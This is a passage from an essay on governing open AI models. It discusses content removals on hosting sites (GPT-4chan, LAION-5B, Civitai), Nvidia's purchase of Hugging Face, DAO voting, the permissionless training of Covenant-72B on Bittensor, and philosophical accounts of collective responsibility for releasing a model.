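Later that month, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University organised an open letter condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan, and more than 300 people signed it. They objected mainly to the bots, and accepted that there can be good reasons to train a model on hateful text, such as learning to detect it. They also acknowledged that AI researchers had no agreed norms for releasing models. The letter may have helped create such norms, but Hugging Face had already acted, and the signatories couldn't have blocked downloads themselves.

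Choksi and colleagues cite GPT-4chan as an example of how hard it is to anticipate misuse. That is true of many models, but GPT-4chan's training data was a fairly clear warning. The harder problem for the company was deciding what to do about a model that was offensive, legal and possibly useful to researchers.

### LAION-5B

The German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion web addresses of images, each with a caption, in March 2022. Developers who trained on it, including Stable Diffusion's, had to download the images from those addresses.

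On 20 December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory published a report by David Thiel on child sexual abuse material in the dataset. Possessing such material is a crime, so Thiel couldn't safely look at the pictures. He used LAION's estimates of which images were unsafe to pick candidates, then compared these with databases of known abuse images. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them.

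LAION withdrew the dataset and an earlier, smaller one as the report came out. It didn't consult the people who used the data, but few of them would have argued for leaving the links up. The withdrawal didn't take any images off the web. Thiel's team reported the addresses to child-protection organisations, which could ask the sites holding the images to delete them.

LAION reissued the dataset as Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from groups such as the Internet Watch Foundation. Researchers who had nothing to do with the problem had gone without an official copy for eight months. People who already had the old version could keep using it, and the reissue did not change models already trained on it.

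Thiel had urged hosts to stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked extra safeguards. Runway, which had published that version against Stability AI's wishes, deleted it from Hugging Face in the same week as the reissue. Another account then posted a copy on the same site and described it as a mirror. Hugging Face could have removed the mirror but left it up.

### Civitai

Civitai is a site for sharing image generators, and especially small add-on files that let them reproduce a particular style, object or face. *Deepfakes on Demand* counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for making images of identifiable people, mostly women. The models had been downloaded nearly 15 million times, and many were on Civitai. The site banned sexual images of real people but allowed models of those people, which anyone could download and use to make such images on their own computer.

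Journalists and researchers had criticised Civitai for years for hosting AI models of real people. On 23 May 2025 it banned these models altogether. It cited new laws, including the American Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, even if AI generated them. It also told users that the ban was a condition of its talks with new payment companies. Its existing card processor was cutting it off that week because of the explicit AI-generated material on the site.

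The payment companies had no formal role in Civitai's rules, but they could take away much of its income. A sponsor who owns a project's computers has similar power, but usually belongs to the project. Civitai's users had no way to question the payment processor's decision, even though the processor objected to explicit material in general, much of which is legal. Users could argue with Civitai, which agreed with some of them but still needed a company to handle its payments.

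In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Each host controls only its own site, so the most permissive of the big hosts decides what stays easy to get. This is the unilateralist's curse again, but with a handful of companies, which are much easier to persuade than millions of users. The ban also probably reduced the use of these models, because a file that moves to another site loses the search page, sample pictures and reviews that led people to it.

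### A community or an audience?

Nobody asked the sites' users to vote on any of these decisions. It isn't obvious that they could have made one.

Choksi and colleagues collected data on 1.12 million models that about 248,000 accounts put on Hugging Face between May 2022 and December 2024. Only 8.5 per cent of the models had any comments or proposed changes. Even counting stray comments and bots, activity on a model lasted about six weeks on average, as in Hugging Face's own survey. The average number of participants was just under two. Activity fell even more steeply among models with larger groups of contributors, whereas popular projects in ordinary open-source software tend to last longer.

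This may be because outsiders can do little with a finished model on its own page. They can correct the documentation or ask why it won't run, but they can't easily improve the weights. They leave when a better model appears. Choksi and colleagues compare this to an ordinary software project having a hostile fork every 50 days.

Some groups survive by moving from one model to the next. People who run models on Apple computers with a tool called MLX, for example, gather around each new release to discuss how to get it working. A few models keep a community of their own. Geneformer, which analyses how active different genes are, has a maintainer who answered users' requests about its data and code, and outsiders have contributed real technical changes to it. On the page for OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper, by contrast, one Hugging Face employee wrote 29 per cent of the comments, mostly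 to help people with technical problems.

For most models, "audience" is a more accurate word than "community". Discussions of Llama 3 were lively, and one thread about refused requests drew 53 replies, but the people complaining could not change Meta's terms. Choksi and colleagues conclude that the lack of lasting communities hinders governance, and they doubt that the principles of open-source software carry over to models.

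Their data covers only the site's own discussion pages, so the six regulars on a chat server would hardly appear in it, however well they governed themselves there. People who rarely comment might also vote on something important. But Debian has an exact list of who can vote, while Hugging Face has millions of users, most of whom have never agreed to decide anything together, and one person can open several accounts.

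### Nvidia buys the host

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. The site hosted 500,000 datasets and a million applications as well as models, and more than 200,000 companies used it. According to Huang, Nvidia was already its largest contributor, with over 500 models and 250 datasets.

Hugging Face belonged to its shareholders, so its users had no say in the sale to Nvidia and no legal right to one. Diario TI's *El control de Hugging Face* reports that about $11.9 billion will go to the shareholders and up to $1 billion to keeping employees from leaving. The people who uploaded the models get nothing from the sale. Eric Hartford, who made an open model called Dolphin, complained about this to Emily Forlini: "If I got a dollar for every download of Dolphin I'd be rich" (*Hugging Face goes from a 'scrappy' startup named after an emoji*,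 2026). Uploaders did get free storage and a large audience, and nobody had promised them a share, but Nvidia is partly paying for a collection that they built.

Forlini also cites a Financial Times report that Hugging Face had turned down $500 million from Nvidia the year before because its founders wanted to keep the platform independent. Delangue didn't confirm the offer. Taha (2026), in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*, quotes him telling CNBC that the company would now run an "independently neutral platform within the Nvidia team".

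According to Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), Nvidia made three promises in its filing with the American securities regulator: Hugging Face will stay open, people will be able to upload and download whatever models they choose, and the platform will support other companies' chips. Huang also promised in his announcement that nobody will have to use Nvidia's computing power, but that isn't in the filing. None of these promises gives users a vote, or an obvious right to sue if Nvidia breaks them.

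Nvidia could also favour its own products without breaking any of these promises. Tobias Mann, a columnist whose argument Diario TI summarises, expects such favouritism to take the form of better documentation, earlier support for new models on its chips, more prominent listings or subsidised computing. Hartford has a similar worry about Transformers, the Hugging Face software library that he calls the gatekeeper for model releases. An Nvidia vice president replied that weights are just numbers, and that open programs already run them on every available kind of chip. That answers the fear that rival chips will stop working, but they could still gradually become less convenient to use. An analyst in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* points out that the owner will also see which models and datasets are becoming popular weeks before the public does.

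By late November 2026 the sale hadn't closed, and Nvidia expected to complete it in the first half of 2027. The US Department of Justice was reviewing it as part of a wider antitrust investigation, according to The Straits Times' *What are the various US federal and state probes faced by Nvidia*. Officials had asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to people familiar with the matter cited in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Such questions are routine in large mergers and may not lead to any action, but Nvidia abandoned its $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2022 after American regulators sued to block it. Huang, who made the fourth promise on Nvidia's behalf, resigned as chief executive on 11 November and had returned to the post by the end of the month.

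### "Everyone can fork our open source"

On a call with reporters, Delangue answered people who distrusted the new owner by saying, "Everyone can fork our open source if they're not happy about it." Zeus Kerravala, an analyst who reported the remark in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia’s Hugging Face deal is a bet on open models* (2026), thinks the risk of a fork is the real check on Nvidia and stronger than any promise. He argues that Nvidia paid for trust and reach, and would lose both if it ran the platform in its own favour.

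A fork would copy Hugging Face's public code, including libraries such as Transformers, but even a complete copy of the site's software would start out empty. Suppose 100,000 people download a popular 50-gigabyte model from the new site. At five cents a gigabyte, those five million gigabytes of traffic would cost the site $250,000, not counting storage for the other three million models. Kerravala gives an estimate of $150 million for Hugging Face's annual revenue and still considers the company underfunded for what it does.

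The accounts on a hosting site are harder to copy than the files. When people download Llama from Meta's page on Hugging Face, they rely on the site to have checked that the page belongs to Meta. A new site would have to repeat this check for every developer, or risk distributing altered files under familiar names. People who moved to it would also lose their followers, their discussions and the access that developers had approved for them.

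*NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face*, by the software company noze, points out that the library people already have for fetching models contacts huggingface.co unless the user changes a setting. Changing it takes a minute, but the user needs another site to point it to. The company also warns that people who save only a model's weights lose the instructions for running it and the compressed versions that others have made.

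Users don't have to build a new host, since Alibaba already runs one called ModelScope, and file-sharing networks can spread the cost of traffic among the people downloading. The greater obstacle is that developers and users each go to the site where the others already are. Each might prefer an independent site but stay because moving alone would achieve nothing. Kerravala is probably right that an outright ban on models for rival chips would drive people away together, but if the site got slightly worse every few months, they would have no obvious time to leave together.

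Some users have made their own copies of models as a precaution. In November a blogger urged people to download their favourite models before the site shut down, according to Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late*, and Delangue replied, "We're not going anywhere!" The fear seems exaggerated. A month earlier Hugging Face had removed a modified version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 for breaking its content policy, but there was no evidence that Nvidia was involved. Saved copies protect people from losing the models they already use, but people would still need somewhere to publish new ones.

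### Do hosts replace communities or stand in for them?

Hosts can do things that a dispersed community can't. They have written rules and paid staff, they can act on a complaint the same day, and victims and courts know where to find them. A group that wanted to limit a model's spread would achieve more by persuading three or four large hosts to refuse it than by asking every user not to upload it.

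However, hosts mostly use this authority after a release. A host could check powerful models before letting anyone download them, but Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf admits to The Next Web that he can't test everything on the site. Acting late was still worthwhile for the add-ons on Civitai, because much of the harm came from large numbers of casual users. It would help far less with a model that is dangerous even if only one person has it.

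The argument against relying on hosts is that they answer to people outside the community. Civitai changed its rules under pressure from payment companies and legislators, after years of criticism had failed, and the founders of Hugging Face decided to sell without asking the people who had uploaded the site's content. A community that leaves every hard question to a host may also never develop its own procedure for making decisions. In BigScience, Hugging Face already had the final say before there was a model to host.

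A host can displace self-government only where some exists, and most models on Hugging Face have never had two people discussing them. The objection that hosts displace self-government is much stronger where there is a working group. Geneformer's maintainer can accept or refuse changes, but Hugging Face can take the page down, and the contributors can't vote the company out. Debian avoids this by running its own archive, under delegates whom the developers can overrule, but few model projects could afford to do the same.

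A host could keep its servers and still share its power, for example by letting an elected panel hear appeals against removals. Voting could be limited to people who had contributed for a year or more, so that nobody could win by opening extra accounts. Nvidia hasn't offered anything like this. Kerravala suggests watching whether the Hugging Face team keeps the right to set the site's policies after the sale. Keeping that right would protect the staff's independence from Nvidia, but users would still have no vote.

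## Can rules written in software replace a central authority?

Some online groups try to guarantee their members a vote by writing it into software. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, keeps its rules in a program on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers store and update together. In *Open Problems in DAOs*, Tan, Merk and colleagues (2024) report more than 13,000 DAOs in 2022 and describe them as closely related to open-source communities. Most of the well-studied ones run financial services, but blockchains are now also used to pay strangers to train AI models together.

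### From a vote to a payment

A DAO issues tokens, which are units of voting power recorded on the ledger. People earn them by working for the group or buy them on a market. A holder might propose paying $50,000 for computing time. The others vote for a fixed period, with one vote per token. If enough votes are cast and most favour the proposal, the program sends the money without needing a treasurer's approval.

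Counting tokens instead of people stops anyone from gaining votes by opening extra accounts, a problem hosting sites would face if they held elections. Someone who splits 1,000 tokens among a hundred accounts still has 1,000 votes. The ledger also keeps a record that anyone can check, which would address the Debian developer's complaint about decisions made in chat channels.

However, the program can only act on things the blockchain controls, such as money, permissions and its own rules. It can't delete a file from a member's disk. A project that wanted to keep its weights private could ask everyone with a copy to put down a deposit, which the program would seize after a leak. But somebody would have to tell the program that a leak had happened and who was responsible, so the group would depend on that person's judgment.

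Even for payments, many DAOs rely on people. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines 48 large, active DAOs on the Ethereum blockchain. Half of them vote on the blockchain, where the program can carry out the result. The other half vote on an outside website, which costs voters nothing and attracts more voters, but a trusted party must then carry out the decision.

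### Who has the votes

Suppose a DAO has a million tokens. An early investor owns 150,000, and 850 members own 1,000 each. The investor proposes something that nearly all the members dislike, but only one in ten of them votes. The proposal passes by 150,000 votes to 85,000, even though 85 of the 86 voters opposed it.

Real holdings are often more concentrated than this. In a companion study of the same 48 DAOs, *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) found that the ten largest holders had more than half the voting power in 39 of them. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) cites an earlier sample where fewer than ten holders or delegates could form a majority in 17 of 21 DAOs.

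In *Who to regulate?*, a European Central Bank working paper, Born, Gati and colleagues found that the top 100 holders had over 80 per cent of the tokens in each of four financial DAOs. Much of this was held by the DAOs themselves and by exchanges, which look after other people's tokens. The researchers couldn't identify about a third of the top voters, so a community might know how a decision was made without knowing who made it.

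Most tokens are never used to vote. Of the 48 DAOs, 36 require holders to register their tokens before voting, and on average holders had registered only 21 per cent of eligible tokens. Exchanges hold many of the rest. In 2022 the exchange Binance registered to vote in one DAO, Uniswap, apparently with its customers' tokens, and withdrew after a public outcry.

Estimates of turnout in DAO votes vary. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites one study that found average participation of 6.3 per cent and another that found 1 to 2 per cent in the latest votes it covered. *QOC DAO* (2025) cites 20 to 30 per cent for critical votes. The studies cover different DAOs and don't all count participation in the same way, and turnout is probably higher when a lot is at stake. Even the highest figure is below the turnout of about 39 per cent when Debian developers voted on AI assistance.

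### Buying a majority

Since most tokens are for sale, an outsider can buy enough of them to win a vote. Somebody acquired enough votes in a DAO named Synthetify to pass a proposal that sent them its treasury, and the program worked as written. Pahari and colleagues cite a review of 28 attacks on DAOs in which ten attackers had bought their voting power on the open market.

Some DAOs make voters lock up their tokens so that an attacker can't vote to loot the treasury and then sell before the price falls. None of the DAOs in the study that did this had suffered such an attack. But some DAOs give the most votes, and the largest share of profits, to people who lock their tokens for up to four years. Many holders don't want to wait that long, so they hand their tokens to an intermediary, which locks them and passes on most of the profits but keeps the votes. One intermediary, Convex, has 53 per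 cent of the voting power in a DAO called Curve.

Busy token holders can delegate their votes to somebody better informed, which raises participation but concentrates power further. Some DAOs let a trusted person veto proposals, and in 13 of the 48 only approved members can make them. These safeguards are sensible for a group that manages millions of dollars, but they bring back the kind of authority that the software was supposed to replace.

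If an AI project put the release of a model to a token vote, a company that wanted the weights published, or a rival that wanted them withheld, could buy enough tokens to outvote the people who built the model. Requiring voters to lock their tokens for a period wouldn't deter a company that expected to gain more from the result than it lost on the tokens.

### Training a model with strangers

Permissionless training means training a model on computers that anyone may connect under published rules, without an organiser's approval. The largest example so far is Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters. The paper *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Covenant AI organised the training on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in its own token, TAO, for work on AI. Bittensor consists of many subnets, each of which sets its participants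 a particular job.

The participants, or peers, each keep a full copy of the model. In every round of training:

1. Each peer starts from the same weights and trains its copy for about 20 minutes on text assigned to it.
2. The peer calculates how much each weight has changed, compresses these changes and uploads them.
3. A program called a validator scores the uploads and selects up to 20 of them.
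4. All the peers download the selected changes, average them and apply the result, so that they have identical weights again.

If three peers' training would raise a weight by 0.06, 0.02 and 0.04, all three raise it by the average, 0.04. Averaging works here because the peers' copies of the model are identical at the start of each round.

Compression makes this possible over ordinary internet connections. The peers divide the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and send only the 64 largest in each block. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its approximate value and 12 for its position, so a block takes 896 bits. At the usual 32 bits per number, the full block would take 131,072 bits, about 146 times as much. Each peer keeps a record of what it left out and adds most of it to the next round's changes. The exchange took about 70 seconds a round.

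The validator has to detect strangers who want the reward without doing the work. It tests the model on small samples of text before and after applying a peer's changes, and gives a higher score to changes that improve the model's predictions. It also checks whether the changes help more with the peer's assigned text than with other text. If they help less, the peer may have copied someone else's upload, so it gets a negative score. The system also scales down unusually large changes so that no single peer can dominate the average.

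In the paper's tests, Covenant-72B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, scoring slightly higher on MMLU, a broad knowledge test (67.1 against 65.6), and lower on several others. This was impressive for a model trained by strangers, but Meta released Llama 2 in 2023. The leading models of 2026 are far stronger, so nobody had much reason to argue about whether Covenant-72B was too dangerous to publish.

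### Twenty peers or seventy?

Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the project had more than 70 independent contributors, while the paper mentions a limit of 20. Both figures are right, because at least 70 different peers contributed over the whole run, but no more than 20 could contribute to a single round. On average, 16.9 peers contributed to each round. About 24 were submitting work at any one time, so that others could take over when a peer dropped out.

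Lidin and colleagues counted identification numbers on the blockchain. They call 70 a minimum because a number can pass from one owner to another. But one owner might have several numbers, so there may have been fewer than 70 independent people or companies.

Unchained also described the contributors' hardware as ordinary. Their internet connections were ordinary, but each peer was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which are designed for data centres. Very few people could therefore afford to join, even though no one needed permission.

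### Who could have stopped the run?

The peers could join and leave freely, but Covenant AI's team chose the model's design and the training text. The team lengthened the training schedule when fewer peers took part than expected, and made each round's changes smaller when progress slowed near the end. Lidin and colleagues don't describe any vote on these decisions. A peer who disagreed could leave, and the rewards would attract a replacement.

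Several others could have interrupted the training. Whoever ran the validator could have stopped selecting uploads. Cloudflare, which stored the uploads, could have closed the accounts. The people who control Bittensor's software could have paused the blockchain, which would also have paused the payments. But none of them could have erased the peers' copies, and a determined group of peers could have arranged new storage and continued unpaid.

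Keeping the weights private would have been much harder, because every peer needed a complete copy to take part. If each of 70 peers had independently had a 99 per cent chance of keeping the model secret, the chance that all of them did would have been about 49 per cent. The organisers also couldn't screen people, since the point was to let anyone in. In the end, Covenant AI published the weights under the Apache licence. It could have withheld the chat version, which it had made on its own, but anyone with the original model could have trained something similar.

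Permissionless training therefore commits a community from the first day to releasing the model. Anyone who wants to keep the finished weights private has to object before the run begins, but the rules give them no obvious way to do so.

### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

On 9 April 2026, about a month after the paper appeared, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, wrote that the network's central promise, that no single entity controlled it, was "a lie". The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that he blamed Jacob Steeves, one of Bittensor's two founders. The two men had once worked together and co-authored the paper that introduced Covenant-72B's scoring method.

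Bittensor has a three-member governing body, the Triumvirate, which approves changes to its software. Dare called this arrangement "decentralization theatre" and said that Steeves really controlled it and made changes whenever he liked. He also accused Steeves of four actions against Covenant AI:

- suspending emissions, the newly created tokens that Bittensor pays to its subnets
- taking away the team's power to moderate its own chat channels
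- deprecating, or officially abandoning, its subnet infrastructure without consultation
- selling large amounts of tokens, visibly and at moments of conflict, to put the team under financial pressure.

According to Unchained, Dare's complaint about emissions was that their suspension had cut off the team's income.

Steeves replied the next day, "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions" (The Block, *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*, 2026). He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's three subnets because the subnets weren't running, and that this had reduced their emissions just as anyone else's sale would. He added that the sales came to less than 1 per cent of his investment in Dare's teams, and that people were bound to notice them because of who he was.

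He admitted he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts in a chat channel, saying Dare had been removing honest criticism. He said he had later restored this power and never removed Dare as a moderator. He didn't know what the accusation about infrastructure meant. He did not answer Dare's most important claim, that he controlled the Triumvirate.

Some users also criticised Covenant AI for leaving without first telling the community that had supported it. TAO fell 15 per cent within two hours of the announcement, from $338 to $285, so its holders lost money because of a decision they had no vote on. Covenant AI was as free to leave as a Debian developer is, but its departure cost other people much more than a developer's would.

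### What the public record settles

BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*, a German report on the dispute, noted that nobody had independently confirmed Dare's allegations. A public ledger can show when an account sold tokens, but not whether the owner wanted to punish someone or had lost faith in the investment.

The two men's accounts of the emissions may also conflict less than they seem to. People who hold TAO can stake it in a subnet by committing it to that subnet's pool, and Bittensor sends more new tokens to subnets with more stake. A large investor who withdraws stake therefore reduces a subnet's income without needing any special power. Dare might experience this as a suspension, and Steeves could truthfully deny having ordered one.

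The evidence on who controls the network is better. Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, which draws on Bittensor's code and documents, says that any two of the Triumvirate's three members can use a single master key to pause the blockchain or change its software. Bittensor's documents describe a Senate of representatives of the largest token holders, but the filing says the running software contains no Senate or any other way for token holders to vote. A separate body, the Rao Foundation, operates the computers that add new entries to the ledger, and Steeves works for it as a core developer.

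This largely supports Dare's general complaint that Bittensor was centralised, but it doesn't prove that Steeves controlled the Triumvirate. Its members work for another organisation, the Opentensor Foundation, which hasn't published their names. Steeves ran that foundation until February 2026, two months before the dispute, so he may well have had influence over them. But the ledger only shows that two keys approved a change, not whether their owners were following instructions.

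Steeves may have had no direct way to suspend emissions, but two of the Triumvirate's three members could have used the key to rewrite the rules that determine emissions. His denial is accurate only if he couldn't direct two of those members, and he didn't discuss whether he could.

Steeves responded to Covenant AI's departure by promising "lock-based subnet ownership", under which control of a subnet would depend on how long its owner had committed to keeping tokens locked. Investors would see in advance that an owner was preparing to leave, and could support another team. This might have softened the fall in TAO's price, but it wouldn't have changed who held the master key. In June 2026 Steeves published a plan to decentralise the whole network by about December 2027, and Blockworks reports that work on a voting system is under way. Until the plan is carried out, Bittensor's users have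 to trust the people who hold the keys to give up control.

### Approved participants and divided weights

Other distributed training projects have kept more control over who takes part. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on up to 14 groups of processors at a time, and Nous Research began training a model called Consilience on its Psyche network. Lidin and colleagues, who compared these models with their own, report that both projects used approved participants.

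| Model | Parameters | Who could take part | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Approved participants | 32.7 |
| Consilience (first run) | 40 billion | Approved participants | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Anyone with the hardware | 67.1 |

MMLU questions have four possible answers, so guessing gives a score of about 25. The scores don't show that open participation produces better models, because the three models differ in size, data and methods, and Covenant AI's team did the testing.

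Approval gives an organiser some of the power that Covenant AI lacked. The organiser can turn away people it doesn't trust, make the others sign an agreement and expel anyone who breaks it. Having fewer participants also makes a leak less likely. If 14 peers each have a 99 per cent chance of keeping a secret, the chance that they all do is about 87 per cent. But somebody has to decide whom to approve, which brings back a central authority.

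The research company Pluralis has proposed a different solution, in which no participant ever holds the full weights. A model like Covenant-72B has 80 layers, so eight participants could each hold ten of them. The first would run the text through its layers and send the results to the second, and so on. If one participant leaked its share, outsiders would have an eighth of the model, which is of little use by itself.

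This would reverse the unilateralist's curse, since all eight holders would have to cooperate to publish the model. In practice, each part needs several holders in case some go offline. Suppose each part has ten holders, and each of the 80 has the same 16 per cent chance as before of wrongly thinking that a harmful model should be released. The whole model would leak only if at least one holder of every part leaked their part. The chance of this is about 21 per cent, whereas a leak would be almost certain if all 80 had full copies.

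The protection depends on the participants being different people. In a permissionless network, somebody could join under eight names, or join repeatedly, and gradually collect the whole model. Preventing this would probably require identity checks, which permissionless networks are designed to avoid. The parts also have to exchange results constantly instead of once every 20 minutes, which makes training over the internet much harder.

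If a divided model worked, though, people could use it only through the network. The network's rules could then limit outsiders as well as members, and the members could tighten those rules later. No vote on open weights can give a community that control. Whether the rules protected anyone would depend on who had the votes.

### If nobody can switch it off

Critics of ownerless networks worry that nobody could end a training run or withdraw a model, as a company can. The participants might live in many countries and not know one another, and each would have a financial reason to continue. The lack of an owner changes little for a model that people can already download. It is a more serious concern for a model divided among thousands of computers, which could stay in use with no owner to ask for help stopping it.

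One reply is that today's networks aren't fully ownerless. Bittensor has its master key, and Covenant AI's run depended on a validator and a commercial storage company. Dare's complaint about hidden control is then reassuring, since it suggests that somebody could have stopped a dangerous run. But it would be odd to rely on that control for safety, because Bittensor plans to remove it and would have to break its promise to its members to keep it.

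Defenders can also point out that the peers need money and hardware. If the rewards stopped, most would presumably leave. Processors are easier to find and cut off than files, especially when each peer needs eight B200s. This is a good argument about training, which needs many expensive machines for months, but a weaker one about running a finished model, which needs far fewer.

A third reply is that the public can watch an open network train a model, whereas companies train theirs in private. Outsiders could test the model as it improved and warn of problems early, but they would still need somebody who could act on the warning.

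A network's rules could let token holders vote to halt a training run, but the process would be slow. If a proposal had to wait two days before a five-day vote, a run like Covenant-72B's would complete about 475 more rounds of training before the vote ended, nearly 8 per cent of the total. Low turnout could also block a halt. If the rules required a quarter of all tokens to take part and holders had registered only 21 per cent, the vote would fail even if every registered holder wanted to stop.

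The program could pay for training in stages and stop paying unless token holders voted to continue, so that apathy would end the run instead of prolonging it. But participants who wanted their rewards would have a reason to vote, and would probably vote to continue. A network could instead let a few trusted people stop a run in an emergency, much as many DAOs give a few people vetoes. That would be faster and probably safer, but those people would be a central authority, and the members would have to decide how to choose them.

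## Who is responsible when a community cannot decide?

Suppose nine people on a chat server each have a copy of a model they have fine-tuned to find security holes. A test shows that the model can also write working attacks on hospital software. Some want to publish it and others want to wait, but they have never agreed on a way to settle such questions. One member uploads the model, and a month later criminals use it to shut down a hospital. The uploader and the criminals are the obvious people to blame, but it is harder to say whether the other eight did anything wrong.

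### Blame for not organising

The philosopher Virginia Held argued in 1970 that a random collection of people can be morally responsible for failing to act together. She imagined seven strangers in a subway car. One of them attacks another and takes several minutes to kill him, while the other five watch. None of the five could stop the attacker alone, but two or more together very probably could, without serious injury. Held thought we would blame the five for failing to act as a group.

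In Held's subway example, everyone can see what needs doing. In another of her examples, people find a man trapped in a collapsed building but can't agree how to free him, and he dies. Held, quoted in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* (Schmid, 2016), says that people in such a case may all be responsible for not organising themselves into a group, even if none of them is responsible for not doing what an organised group should have done.

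The nine developers are in much the same position. They disagreed in good faith about whether to publish, but they all knew that a decision was coming and that they had no way to make it. They could have agreed in an hour to vote and wait for the result. Held's argument is strongest after the test on hospital software, because the need to organise was obvious by then.

*Collective Omissions and Responsibility* (Petersson, 2007) reports Stanley Bates's objection that Held's strangers aren't really unorganised, because they can already discuss what to do and so have at least an informal way of deciding. The nine have a chat channel, but the millions of people who download models have nothing similar.

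It is also hard to say who belongs to the group that failed. Petersson imagines a man trapped under a girder that any two people could have lifted. Every pair of people in the world failed to lift it, but we would blame only those who could have helped and knowingly didn't. Petersson adds that members of an acting group must see themselves as part of a unit that can act. The nine would probably pass this test if they had been asking each other "what should we do about this?", but a stranger who once downloaded an earlier version would not.

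Schmid changes the subway case so that one passenger calls the police and begs the others for help, but they all look away. Held considered every member of such a group responsible, though perhaps to different degrees. Schmid thinks the passenger who tried deserves no blame, although she belongs to the group that failed. If one of the nine had proposed a vote on Monday and nobody had answered, the people who ignored her would be to blame.

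### Whose duty was it?

Philosophers who broadly agree about the subway case disagree about who had a duty to do what. Collins (2013), in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties*, argues that only moral agents can have duties to act, and that a group without enough structure is not a moral agent. An individual also can't have a duty to do what only a group can do. But individuals can have a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act, and once that group exists, it has the duty to act. On this view, each of the nine should have proposed a voting rule or answered someone else's proposal.

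In a later book, *Group Duties*, Collins divides groups into combinations, coalitions and collectives. Gendreau (2020), in a review of the book, explains that this division is meant to show what membership of a group requires of individuals. Björnsson, in *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, identifies two central claims in the book. The first is that a group needs a decision procedure to have duties. The second is that when people say a group without one ought to do something, they should be understood as saying that each member has a duty to coordinate with the others.

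Bill Wringe thinks an unorganised group can have a duty of its own. In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, he accepts that a duty must be addressed to somebody who can deliberate, but denies that this person must be the one who has the duty. If young children must be quiet in a theatre, we address their parents, who must keep the children quiet, not just be quiet themselves. On this view, the nine as a group had a duty to prevent the harm, and each member had to help the group fulfil it, for example by organising a vote.

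Wringe and Collins would therefore give the nine almost the same advice, but for different reasons. Wringe thinks the members must organise because their group already has a duty, while Collins thinks they must organise because of the good an organised group could do. Wringe's view also covers what the other eight might feel afterwards. In *Collective Regret and Collective Obligation without Collective Agents*, Wringe (2025) argues that people can appropriately feel a kind of collective regret even if no one was in a position to prevent a harm, as long as they could have formed a group that was.

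Anne Schwenkenbecher takes a position between these two. *Joint Moral Duties* (2014) describes a motorcyclist trapped under a burning car in 2011. After smaller groups had failed, eight passers-by lifted the car and saved him. None of them could have lifted it alone, so none had an individual duty to lift it, but she thinks they had a joint duty. If they had walked away, we would accuse them of failing to save him, not just of failing to do their individual parts.

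People can have a joint duty only if they are able to fulfil it together, so Schwenkenbecher thinks such duties are rare. In *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, she denies that all humans together can have one, because they aren't capable of joint action. The nine were capable of keeping a file private together, as long as none of them was determined to publish it.

Holly Lawford-Smith is more sceptical. She thinks that telling an uncoordinated group what it ought to do demands action from something that can't act, and often doesn't help its members work out what they should do themselves. If it takes three people to push a broken-down car and two refuse, the third has no duty to push alone. Like Collins, she gives individuals a duty to take steps towards organising. This may take very little effort, because often a person need only signal that she will help if others do.

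Lawford-Smith makes an exception for goods that need a contribution from everybody. Suppose a supermarket will stop providing plastic bags only if no customer complains. "The customers shouldn't complain" then means that each customer ought not to complain. Withholding a model also needs everybody's cooperation, so even a sceptic can say that each of the nine ought not to upload it. These individual duties would be enough if the nine agreed that publishing was harmful, but they didn't, so they still needed a way to decide.

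A member might also say that holding back was pointless because somebody else was bound to publish. In *Distributing Collective Obligation*, Aas argues that reasonable doubt about the others isn't enough to excuse her, and that she must also be ready to do her part if they do theirs. She could write, "I'll delete my copy if all of you delete yours." She would lose nothing if they refused, and she would learn whether her doubts were justified.

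Schwenkenbecher argues in *Structural Injustice and Massively Shared Obligations* that people in large, dispersed groups can share an obligation that they fulfil through separate acts. Declining to repost a dangerous model might be one such act.

### Control and many hands

In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert (2026), founder of the open-source publishing system Drupal, thinks we should start with what each person controls when assigning responsibility. He argues that a company offering a closed model usually controls its training, release and use, whereas open weights split this control among several parties. The developer decides how to train and test the model and whether to publish it. The host decides which files to check and what to tell users about them. Companies that build products decide what data and tools the model can reach, and users are responsible for deliberate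 misuse.

Buytaert compares this with Drupal. Its developers are responsible for how they handle security flaws, which they keep private until a fix is ready, but they aren't responsible for a fraudulent website merely because somebody built it with their software.

He would regulate AI the way governments regulate driving, with separate rules for people who make cars, drive them and serve alcohol to drivers. He would allow a government to block a release only with clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open model met the first condition, though he expected that one eventually would.

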